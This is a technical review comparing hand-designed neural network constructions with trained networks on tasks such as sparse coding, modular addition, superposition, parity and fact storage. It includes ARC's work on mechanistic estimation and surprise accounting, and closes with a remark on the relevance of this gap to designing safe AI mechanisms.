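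*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder isn't expressive enough. The encoder takes weighted sums of a few measurements and passes each sum through its own nonlinear function, so it can't adjust one entry for what the others already explain. ISTA makes this adjustment by subtracting, at each step, what the current entries explain. With 16 features, 8 measurements and 3 active features, sparse coding recovered codes that matched the true ones more than 10 percent better than the autoencoder's did.

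In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a hand-specified algorithm, FISTA, beat a trained encoder, but only with a good dictionary. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly, even with 10,000 features. With the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder had learned, it did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder. A classical dictionary-learning method worked well for up to a few hundred features, but at 10,000 the correlation between its codes and the true ones fell to about 0.3.

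On real activations the differences are small. On eight text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.8 percent with the classical method and 94.6 percent with a sparse autoencoder. A linear classifier applied directly to the activations got 95.6 percent. ALISTA's success with a known dictionary is therefore weak evidence about this problem, where the hard part is finding the dictionary.

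### Adding with waves

Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock. With modulus p = 5, the answer to 3 + 4 is 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. In 2022, Nanda and Lieberum found that people could read the algorithm for this task from the weights of a small trained transformer. The algorithm represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) then gave explicit formulas for a simpler network, which has one hidden layer and squares each neuron's summed input instead of applying a ReLU.

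For the numbers n and m, a hidden neuron computes

(cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂))²

where k is the neuron's frequency and φ₁ and φ₂ are phases, which shift the two waves. Expanding the square gives several terms, one of which is a wave in n + m. The readout for a possible answer q multiplies the neuron's output by cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases cancel in one of the resulting terms, which is

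½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

This term is largest when q is the right answer. For p = 5 there are two useful frequencies, and for 3 + 4 their waves add up as follows, leaving out the factor of ½:

| Possible answer q | Wave with k = 1 | Wave with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

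The square also produces unwanted terms, such as those that depend on n − m or on n alone. These terms all contain leftover phases, so Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random for many neurons of the same frequency, and the terms average out. The formula therefore becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) uses the same argument.

Trained networks with the same architecture learned the same waves, and their phases came close to satisfying φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. But the networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needed. Gromov attributes this to training's ability to adjust individual phases so that they cancel better than random ones.

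A designer can adjust the phases too. A short calculation, which isn't in Gromov's paper, shows that six neurons per frequency are enough to cancel every unwanted term exactly. Their φ₁ values are 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°, and φ₂ = 4φ₁ for each. This takes 12 neurons for p = 5 and 288 for p = 97, the modulus in Gromov's main experiments. Since the result is exact, a trained network can't be more accurate, though it might need fewer neurons.

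The formula extends to some other tasks. For n² + m², the first layer uses the squares of n and m instead of n and m themselves. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives a version for sums of many terms. A network with 5,000 neurons trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learned similar weights.

For (n + m)², Gromov's formula is right only about half the time, because most possible answers have two square roots and the formula uses just one. The trained network's readout responds to both. Summing the readout weights for the two roots would fix the formula.

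Gromov's networks also learned multiplication, for which he had no formula. When p is prime, writing non-zero numbers as powers of a suitable number turns their multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 = 2³ and 4 = 2², so 3 × 4 = 2⁵, which leaves a remainder of 2. The addition formula can then add the exponents modulo p − 1, though zero needs separate treatment. Gromov also had no formula for the function n³ + nm² + m, but training has no advantage to explain there, because his trained network never got more than 1 percent of unseen cases right.

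### Why training finds waves

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani and colleagues offer an explanation of why gradient descent would find a formula that works. The principle is that, among all networks whose weights have the same overall size, training tends towards the one with the largest margin, which is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer.

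The table for p = 5 illustrates why this would favour using every frequency. With the first wave alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.31, a lead of 0.69. With both waves at half strength, the scores are 1 and −0.25, and the lead is 1.25.

Researchers usually justify this principle for losses based on probabilities. Gromov's networks learned the waves with squared error and no penalty on the size of the weights, so maximising the lead may be only part of the reason.

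### Three numbers that describe a large autoencoder

The third task is storing sparse features in superposition and recovering them with a ReLU at the output, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues described the trained networks but could not calculate their loss. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) calculated it in *The Persian Rug* for large networks whose features are all equally common and equally important.

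They multiplied the input and output matrices together, which gives one number for the effect of each feature on each output. In large trained networks these numbers are strikingly uniform. In one network with 512 features, every feature's effect on its own output was about 1.29, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and every bias was about −0.18. The effects on other features' outputs looked like random noise. Each output is therefore roughly

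ReLU(a(x + noise) + b)

where a and b are the same for all features. The noise is the interference from other active features. When there are many features, it follows a bell curve, so only its standard deviation σ matters, and the loss depends on just a, b and σ.

The first two can take any value, but σ has a lower limit. If features are active with probability p and there are R features per dimension, then

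σ² ≥ (4p − 3p²)(R − 1)/12

For p = 0.01 and four features per dimension, σ is at least 0.1, while an active feature averages 0.5.

Cowsik and colleagues then built weights that reach this limit exactly. They start from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, and keep as many of its columns as the network has dimensions. Each feature's code is its row of the shortened table. They find a and b numerically. A picture of the resulting weights looks like a Persian rug, but the pattern doesn't affect the network's performance.

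They plotted the loss of this construction and of trained networks against the degree of compression, and they describe the curves as essentially the same. A difference of a percent or so could be too small to see in a plot, but one as large as the 12 percent in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's ReLU network would probably be visible.

The match between theory and training applies to large networks. The theory lets the number of features grow while p and R stay fixed. In the experiments, trained weights were still uneven at 128 features, especially when the features were rare and the compression was strong, but they were nearly uniform by 8,192 features.

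A case with four features and two dimensions shows why size matters. The Hadamard matrix is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Feature 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Feature 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Feature 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If we keep columns 3 and 4, features 1 and 3 get opposite codes, and so do features 2 and 4. The ReLU can then remove the interference when only one feature of a pair is active, as it did for f₁ − f₂. If we keep columns 1 and 2 instead, features 1 and 3 get identical codes, and no readout can distinguish them. Both choices have the same σ, so the details of the code matter a lot in a small network. They average out only when there are many features.

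Cowsik and colleagues also calculate that when p is small compared with 1/R, the loss per feature is proportional to p²R, ignoring logarithmic factors. They show that replacing the ReLU with any other function that treats each output separately could improve the loss by at most a constant factor. That limit doesn't apply to ISTA, because each entry of its estimate depends on the others. With enough measurements, such methods can recover sparse features exactly.

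### What made these tasks easier for theory

All three tasks have data whose distribution is known and highly symmetric. Every entry of a HyperLISTA test signal was equally likely to be active, modular addition works the same way for every number, and the autoencoder's features were interchangeable. Because of this symmetry, the best weights can follow a simple pattern, and a theorist only has to find the pattern and a few constants: three for HyperLISTA, a set of phases for modular addition, and a and b for the autoencoder.

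Random facts are symmetric only on average, but each network has to store one particular table of them, so its weights can't reduce to a pattern and a few constants. Published theory on storing random facts has matched training's exponent but not its prefactor.

The theorists also had good trained networks to learn from. LISTA showed that a few layers could be enough, and both Gromov and Cowsik's team could check their formulas against trained weights. They had to explain a solution that already existed, which is easier than finding one without knowing whether it exists.

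## When does gradient descent miss a better solution that is known to exist?

Gradient descent can miss a better solution because the gradient may not lead towards it, because the solution may not score better on the training objective, or because it may work only when the weights are almost exactly right. All three reasons apply to parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, although small networks that compute it exactly have existed since the 1980s.

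### Parity with hidden bits

A network with n hidden neurons can tell whether a string of n bits has an odd number of 1s. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, describe a design that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. Each hidden neuron adds up the bits. The first switches on if there is at least one 1, the second if there are at least two, and so on. The output adds the values of the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts those of the even-numbered neurons. For 1011, three neurons are on and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Training from a random start could also find weights for this task.

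The task becomes much harder if only some of the bits count and the network has to discover which. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked a random subset of d bits and labelled each string by the parity of that subset. Their network had 10d ReLU neurons, enough to compute any such parity. At around d = 30, its accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train it.

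To explain this, they asked how much the gradient would change if the hidden subset were a different one. With squared error and labels of ±1, the subset affects the gradient only through the average of h(x) · g(x), where h is the parity and g is the slope of the network's output with respect to a weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. For uncorrelated functions of this kind, the squares of these averages can't add up to more than the average of g². There are 2^d possible subsets to share that total, so the variance of the gradient across subsets is at most

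G² / 2^d

where G² is a bound on the average squared slope, summed over all weights. For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no larger than G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from random examples adds noise of roughly G divided by the square root of their number, so the signal would emerge only with about a billion examples per step. The bound holds for any architecture, and a bigger network helps only if G grows exponentially too.

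The data contain enough information to identify the parity. Each example is a linear equation in binary arithmetic, and *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that Gaussian elimination can solve the equations with a number of examples proportional to d. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the variance bound doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, because a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual inputs. Ordinary training, which averages those gradients, does fail.

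### Teaching the steps

Gradient descent learns parities over small subsets of bits more easily. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) cites a lower bound on training steps that grows as n^k for k hidden bits among n, so gradient descent can readily learn a parity of two bits.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the task into pairs. If bits are written as 1 and −1, their parity is their product. For hidden bits 2, 5, 7 and 8, the training data first include the product of bits 2 and 5, the product of bits 7 and 8, and then the product of those two. There are only 435 pairs among 30 bits, compared with about a billion subsets. Training then removes the intermediate products one level at a time, until the network computes them all in its own layers. Huang, Zhu and colleagues prove that this takes a number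 of examples polynomial in n, and that the trained network answers in a single pass.

So better training has removed this failure, but only when the trainer can supply the intermediate products, which is almost the same as already knowing the hidden bits. The proof also uses a heavily simplified transformer. Its MLP is a fixed function that multiplies two bits, and the training rounds the attention weights to integers after every step.

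In an earlier experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k images, each containing one line that sloped up or down, and trained it to give the parity of the slopes. When they trained it only on the final answer, it learned more slowly as k grew, and once k was large enough it made no progress even with 20,000 steps. When they added the slope of each line as a training target, 2,500 steps were enough.

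### Weights that must be exact

Chiang and Cholak built a transformer with two layers that computes the parity of a whole string of any length. It works as follows:

1. An attention head averages over all n tokens, which gives k/n, where k is the number of ones.
2. Each position i carries the number i/n. Three ReLU neurons compare it with k/n and produce a positive value only at position k.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even ones. The difference between them shows whether k is odd.

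The network classified every string tested correctly, at lengths up to 1,000. But when the number of tokens, n, is even, its final score is within 2/n² of zero. With 1,000 tokens, it assigns the right answer a probability of about 50.00005 percent, so a training loss based on probabilities is almost the same as for a coin toss.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed variance, can make the loss arbitrarily low if one omits the small constant that software normally adds for stability. A small error in the weights can still make the network fail. One weight must equal 1 for the network to compute k/n. If it is 1.002 and the string contains 500 ones, the network marks position 501 instead of 500 and gives the opposite answer. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, the loss oscillated so quickly that gradient descent would have been very unlikely to correct even a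 small error. They also trained transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads and the same position encodings under many settings, and none learned parity.

Later theory has made the construction more realistic. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity, and constructs a four-layer one that can, without layer normalisation or position encodings that depend on the length of the string. This shows that a fairly standard transformer can represent parity, but not that training can find the weights.

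Chiang and Cholak did fix a milder failure, in transformers trained to check whether a string begins with a 1. After training on strings of length 10, the networks were hardly better than chance at length 1,000. If the first token gets 20 times the attention weight of any other, it has 69 percent of the total among 10 tokens but only 2 percent among 1,000. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, corrects for this dilution, and with that change the networks reached perfect accuracy on the long strings.

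### A lower loss and a worse counter

Another simple test is to recognise strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM for this task by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps in memory. In their network, one memory value goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b, so it returns to zero when the string is complete. This works for any number of a's.

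They then trained the same architecture in 3,360 configurations. They used training strings with up to 21 a's and chose the network with the lowest loss on strings with 22 to 71 a's. That network failed from 73 a's onwards, predicting the end of the string one b too early. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, it got 77 percent of the predictable symbols right.

The network's memory seemed to leak, and a calculation shows why training might not correct the leak. Suppose the counter loses 0.01 percent of its value at every step, and the network ends the string when the counter falls below 0.5. When one b is still missing, the counter should be exactly 1.

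| Number of a's | Counter with one b missing | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | waits for the last b |
| 21 | 0.96 | waits for the last b |
| 50 | 0.75 | waits for the last b |
| 73 | 0.47 | ends too early |
| 100 | 0.01 | ends too early |

On strings with up to 21 a's, the leak changes no decision and barely affects the loss. Collecting more data of the same kind would hardly help, because each further a has a probability of 0.7, so a string with 73 or more appears about once in 200 billion.

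The correct network can have a higher training loss than a wrong one. Suppose that, in 100 places where the next symbol should be "a" with probability 0.7, the training data contain 75 a's and 25 b's. The correct probabilities give a loss of 82.0 bits and the sample's own frequencies give 81.1, so minimizing the loss favors the sample's frequencies. In the experiment, the hand-built network and the best trained one had the same loss, 0.358. A network trained without early stopping reached 0.357, but its test accuracy was only about 65 percent.

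Penalizing large weights, the usual remedy for overfitting, makes the problem worse here because an LSTM retains its whole memory only if the input to one of its gates is very large. Lan and colleagues used weights of 127 in their hand-built network. With a penalty on squared weights, the lowest total loss they found was about 37,200 near that network and 42 near the best trained one. The choice of 127 exaggerates the difference, since by the leak calculation a gate input of about 16 would be enough for 1,500 a's. But with every weight eight times smaller, the total would still be about 580.

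Lan and colleagues got the opposite ranking with an objective that adds the bits needed to write down the weights to the bits needed to encode the data. A whole number like 127 takes few bits to write down, while a typical trained weight needs a long fraction. The hand-built network scored about 3,900 bits and the trained one about 5,900. Gradient descent can't minimise this total, however, because it changes in jumps as the weights change.

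### Starting from the right answer

If the objective is at fault, training that starts from a perfect network should move away from it. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three formal languages. With penalties on the weights, the test loss rose to between 0.3 and 5 percent above the optimum. Without penalties it rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, which is weak evidence from a single random seed. The test also weighted strings by their probability, so a failure to count correctly on long strings would barely affect the loss.

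Abudy and colleagues then minimised the number of bits by genetic search, which mutates networks and keeps the better ones. The search began with a perfect network in the population and mostly kept it or found a shorter one that was nearly as good. But this objective doesn't always favour the exact solution either. For strings with two kinds of brackets, the search replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2 percent too high.

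In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) developed a description-length objective that gradient descent can minimise and tested it on parity. They compared a random initialisation with weights compiled from a short program.

| Start | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary | not measured | 56% |
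| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 60% |
| Compiled weights | description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks fitted the training data perfectly. Under the new objective, unlike the old one, the correct weights score much better than the alternatives, but gradient descent doesn't reach them from a random start.

### Eight digits in theory, three in practice

In theory, neural networks can approximate smooth functions very accurately. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained ReLU networks on a very smooth function of eight variables and never got more than three correct digits. Compressed sensing, which fits a sparse combination of polynomials, got nearly eight correct digits from the same kind of samples.

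They prove that a network can match this. They choose its architecture and training procedure so that it imitates the polynomials, so it can't do better than the polynomials do. Ordinary training is more flexible. On a less smooth function of eight variables, the best trained networks had about a fifth of the polynomial method's error. On a function with a sudden jump, the polynomial method didn't converge in two or more dimensions.

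The comparison on the smooth function wasn't quite equal. Adcock and Dexter ran most of the training in single precision and stopped it at a mean squared error of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a typical error of 0.0007, or about three digits of accuracy. The polynomial method ran in double precision. But the stopping rule can't fully explain the networks' lower accuracy, because they report that training in double precision rarely gave more than four digits.

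The jump shows what else goes wrong. A ReLU network can imitate a step from 0 to 1 with

ReLU(x/ε) − ReLU(x/ε − 1)

which rises over a distance of ε. Its overall error shrinks only as the square root of ε, so an error of 0.001 takes weights of about a million. The trained networks started with small weights and a shrinking step size, and their weights never grew nearly that large.

Gradient descent can have trouble fitting even the function y = x. *DeePoly* (2025) trained networks with tanh, an S-shaped function that is almost straight near zero. One neuron, w₁ tanh(w₂x), can approximate y = x arbitrarily closely if w₂ is tiny and w₁ is 1/w₂. For an error of one millionth at x = 1, w₂ must be about 0.0017 and w₁ about 577. Changing w₂ by just 0.0001 then changes the slope by 6 percent, so the two weights have to change together to keep their product close to 1.

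Some of the original gap came from using Adam, since better optimisers reduce the error. For one neuron in single precision, Adam's average error was 0.016, while L-BFGS, which estimates how the slope changes, got 0.0003. *SUPN* (2025) reports that a method that uses more information about curvature reached a lower training loss on the function |x| than Adam or BFGS, in far fewer passes through the data. However, *DeePoly* found a limit to the precision of its networks, and double precision improved that limit only about tenfold.

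### Attention that learns less than it could

Gradient descent missed a simple, better solution in the experiments behind the random-fact challenge. Networks with learned attention stored fewer facts than those with fixed uniform attention, although they could have made their attention uniform by setting their query and key weights, which determine the attention scores, to zero.

The researchers trained 11 copies of each network from different random starts and repeated every search for the limit four times. Results were least stable for the networks with learned attention, whose capacity fell sharply when most or all of the copies had to succeed instead of just one. This suggests that the starting weights matter a lot, as they did for the two-neuron name network. An obvious test would be to start the query and key weights at zero, where the network already has the better solution, but the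 researchers don't report trying it.

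## Why does gradient descent win when it wins, and what does the margin say about theory?

Gradient descent often beats theoretical constructions because it fits the network to the same loss and inputs later used to compare the two, while many constructions come from proofs about other inputs or much larger networks. Training can also set each weight separately, adapt the layers to each other, and use methods that nobody has thought of or can prove correct. The measured cases allow a rough test of each cause.

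### The actual loss on the actual inputs

Comparing ISTA with LISTA in sparse coding isolates the effect of the inputs, because both have the same layers. Gregor and LeCun fitted only LISTA to the kind of signal used in the test, and it needed far fewer steps than ISTA. The loss also matters. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed only its exponent, the same network switched from the naive solution to sharing its neurons.

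But designers can also fit a construction to the actual inputs, and some margin remains even then. Garcia and colleagues fit the first layer of their best construction to the same keys and values that the trained network gets, and it still needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters. They used least squares, so a mismatch with the training loss could explain part of that gap. Such a mismatch can't easily explain the 12 percent shortfall of the binary codes, which have the same loss and inputs as the trained network.

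### Separate weights and matching layers

Tuning weights separately also helped with the binary codes. With the trained network's codewords held fixed, fitting every input weight instead of just two values reduced the excess loss from 13 percent to 5 percent. But ALISTA had a lower error than LISTA even though it left almost nothing to training, so training every weight separately can make a network worse when a formula already gives good weights.

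*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers can solve arithmetic and recall tasks accurately when only their embeddings are trained and all other weights stay random. This shows that the tasks can be solved this way, but not that the networks use their capacity well. In the random-fact experiments, even with a trained readout, networks with random embedding weights stored far fewer facts than those with hand-written ones.

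The layers of the binary-code network had also adapted to each other, which accounted for about two thirds of the damage from replacing its readout with a pseudoinverse.

The hybrids in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* are evidence against a large role for layers changing together. If this mattered a lot, training the encoder and decoder together should have given more than the product of their separate gains, but it gave less. Most of the benefit seems to be available from training one layer while the other stays fixed.

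### Methods nobody had thought of

The athlete-name network is the best example of a new idea from training. Once its designers had found the cancelling trick in the trained weights, they needed no fine tuning to write a smaller network, only the idea. (They measured no difference in accuracy, though, so this case has no margin to explain.)

Designing a construction to be easy to prove can also limit its performance, as may have happened with the sparse construction for ANDs, which avoids negative weights. But theorists already had a dense construction that resembles the trained circuit, and people had compared training with the sparse one instead.

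Gradient descent fails on the parity problem, but according to *The subset parity learning problem*, an undergraduate could solve it in a few hours and, with more time, choose weights by hand that implement the solution.

### Four readings of a margin

A margin can mean that theory lacks a mechanism, but it can also have three less interesting explanations.

| Source of the margin | Typical sign | Example |
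|---|---|---|
| Unknown mechanism | A construction with everything known built in still falls clearly short | Networks that exploit the mixing matrix |
| Untuned constants | The exponents match, and adjusting a few numbers narrows the gap | ANDs of random vectors, where a better threshold needs a quarter of the dimensions |
| Mismatched objective | The ranking changes with the loss, the inputs or the size | The sparse construction for ANDs |
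| Little effort by the designers | The gap closes soon after others try | Random facts |

The signs can conflict, as they did in the random-fact challenge. The nearly equal exponents at 90 percent accuracy suggested untuned constants, while the very different weights suggested an unknown mechanism. AI agents soon closed the 9.7-fold gap, but the trained network's mechanism is still unknown.

Poor training can distort a margin as well. One of the architectures tested before the challenge stored surprisingly few facts, and a reader traced this to training by copying in weights from a network without normalisation. The copied weights got all 672 facts right, while direct training had never got more than 504. Someone could therefore have beaten the trained score and still been well below what the network can store.

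The theorems on fact storage predict only how fast network size grows with the number of facts, so a trained network that is 6 or 20 times smaller than a constructed one doesn't contradict them. The gap does show that engineers can't yet use the theory to decide how large a network to build.

### Equal scores, different methods

Closing a margin doesn't show that the construction works like the trained network, because many different sets of weights can produce the same accuracy. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 5 percent of inputs. If their errors are independent, they will both fail on about 0.25 percent of inputs. If they share a method, they will probably fail on many of the same inputs, but their accuracy will still be 95 percent. Shared errors don't prove that the networks share a method either, since some inputs are hard for any method.

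Two networks with equal scores can also differ in how useful they are to the rest of a model. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* reports a tradeoff between how many facts an MLP can store and how well a transformer can use them.

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats an explanation as a *mechanistic estimate*, a prediction of a network's accuracy or loss deduced from its structure without averaging over test runs. The estimate can be very crude, like guessing, without looking at any weights, that a network choosing among ten positions will be 10 percent accurate.

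ARC judges an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computation and compares it with random sampling. Sampling is hard to beat because 10,000 random lists are enough to measure the 432-parameter network's accuracy of 95.3 percent to within about 0.2 percentage points. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks.

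The three networks that find the second-largest number give three different results:

- For the one with 10 parameters, a handful of operations predicts the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.
- For the one with 32 parameters, ARC's estimates roughly match sampling.
- For the one with 432 parameters, nobody at ARC had matched sampling by January 2026, and the group said it would regard that as a major breakthrough.

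The last network is also the one for which ARC wrote a construction with 99 percent accuracy. Theory did better on the usual comparison of scores, but by this measure it still did worse than simply running the network.

### Counting bits of surprise

Sampling sets a practical standard, but it doesn't say when an explanation is complete. For that, ARC uses *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

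Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so without any explanation the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other half. Checking this takes 23 bits in total, and no surprise remains, because "A or not A" is always true.

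The network with 10 parameters works out at about 40 bits. It compares its two inputs through a difference of the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, whose coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs lie in. ARC's explanation needs these checks:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four feedback weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in four regions | 4 |
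| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048, in two regions | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks. ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that went into the network, also in bits. If the two match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. They plausibly match here, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. Nobody has measured the amount of optimisation exactly, but it can't exceed the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight.

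Checking region by region wouldn't work for a deep network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon contain far more bits than the weights.

The count also depends on what one assumes. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, but as 4 bits if it could have been any of the 16 possible functions of two bits. ARC's researchers have acknowledged that the choice of assumptions is somewhat arbitrary and that they hadn't resolved the problem.

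Storing 10,000 random facts with 1,000 possible labels takes about 100,000 bits. In surprise accounting, that is also the surprise of a network that knows them all, and the total is the same if we check the facts one by one. Since the labels are random, training must have put at least that much information into the weights. ARC accepts a look-up table as a good enough explanation if no explanation has a lower total. A list of the facts could therefore count as a full explanation of a network whose weights nobody knows how to write, so surprise accounting measures a different kind of understanding from the unexplained margin.

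### Shorter proofs and tighter bounds

A proof can also test an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 copies of a small transformer to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The average accuracy was 99.92 percent. They then wrote computer-assisted proofs of a lower bound on each network's accuracy.

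The networks' attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1, and they copy what they attend to. In the list 20, 50, 48, 31, the 48 gets only about a twelfth as much attention as the 50, so the networks output 50.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
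| Use the whole explanation of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without a trick for bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is much shorter because, in this architecture, a network that is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers must also be right on the longer combinations of those lists. The third proof relies on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

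This finding describes some copies better than others, so Gross and colleagues could compare them. They found that a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. For one type of proof, differences in how closely the attention followed this single pattern accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade explanations from any source, because it needs only the explanation and the weights.

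A proof has to assume, though, that the errors it can't account for add up in the worst possible way, so the 30 points between 99.92 and 70.2 percent should not be read as ignorance. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't establish the signs must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues ran into this when they simplified three matrices separately. The actual error in the product was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless.

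ARC therefore gives up the guarantee. In its *heuristic explanations*, it assumes there is no further structure until someone points it out, much as one might estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. For the same transformers, the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds, but an estimate can be wrong if someone has overlooked a pattern.

### Progress in 2026

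In 2026, ARC's researchers beat sampling at estimating the average outputs of wide networks with random weights. Take a neuron with weights 3 and 4 whose two independent inputs follow the standard bell curve. The weighted sum has a standard deviation of 5, so the average output after the ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 by sampling takes about 85,000 runs.

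In later layers the sums no longer follow an exact bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks, from layer to layer, the averages of the neurons' values, how those values vary together, and a limited number of corrections to the bell curve. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general method, which is to do one step of the calculation exactly, then simplify the result before the next step so that the work doesn't grow exponentially.

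For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that their method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did.

Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of neurons per layer, and K is the highest order of correction they track. With K = 3 and n = 256, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply the squared error by 512. The first phase of AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and one entrant found that the method did worse than sampling there. According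 to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which gives the same L/n as 4 layers of 256.

None of this covers trained networks yet. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order corrections important, and the method wouldn't identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply that information as "advice", updated at every training step.

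### Could the rest be noise?

A small unexplained margin may have no explanation shorter than the weights. Gross and colleagues similarly suspect that there may often be no short, understandable reason why errors inside networks don't build up.

In the binary-code network, the variation among the large weights lowers the loss, but each weight may be adjusted to the chance overlaps around its neuron, in which case the variation would follow no simple formula. To test this, one could keep the codewords fixed and refit the weights from several random starts. If the same values came back each time, the code would determine them, even if predicting them required a long calculation.

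The weights of Cowsik and colleagues' autoencoders were more uniform in larger networks, as one would expect if the unevenness came from accidents that average out. Nobody has measured whether the 12 percent gap also shrinks with size.

A small remaining error can also have an exact explanation. ARC could calculate the error rate of the 10-parameter network from its weights, even though the network's rare errors look like noise.

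In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano says that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation. But he thinks the chance is less than even that finding the explanation takes little more effort than finding the phenomenon. For a trained network, finding the phenomenon means training the network.

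## What does the margin mean for specifying safe mechanisms by design?

The margin measures how many more parameters a designed mechanism needs than a trained one. Published constructions for storing facts need several times as many parameters as trained networks, while hand-written weights for addition already need fewer. The margin matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to build safe systems out of parts that people have specified. Someone who writes a mechanism knows what it is supposed to do and may be able to prove that it does so, whereas people have to find out what a trained network does after training it.

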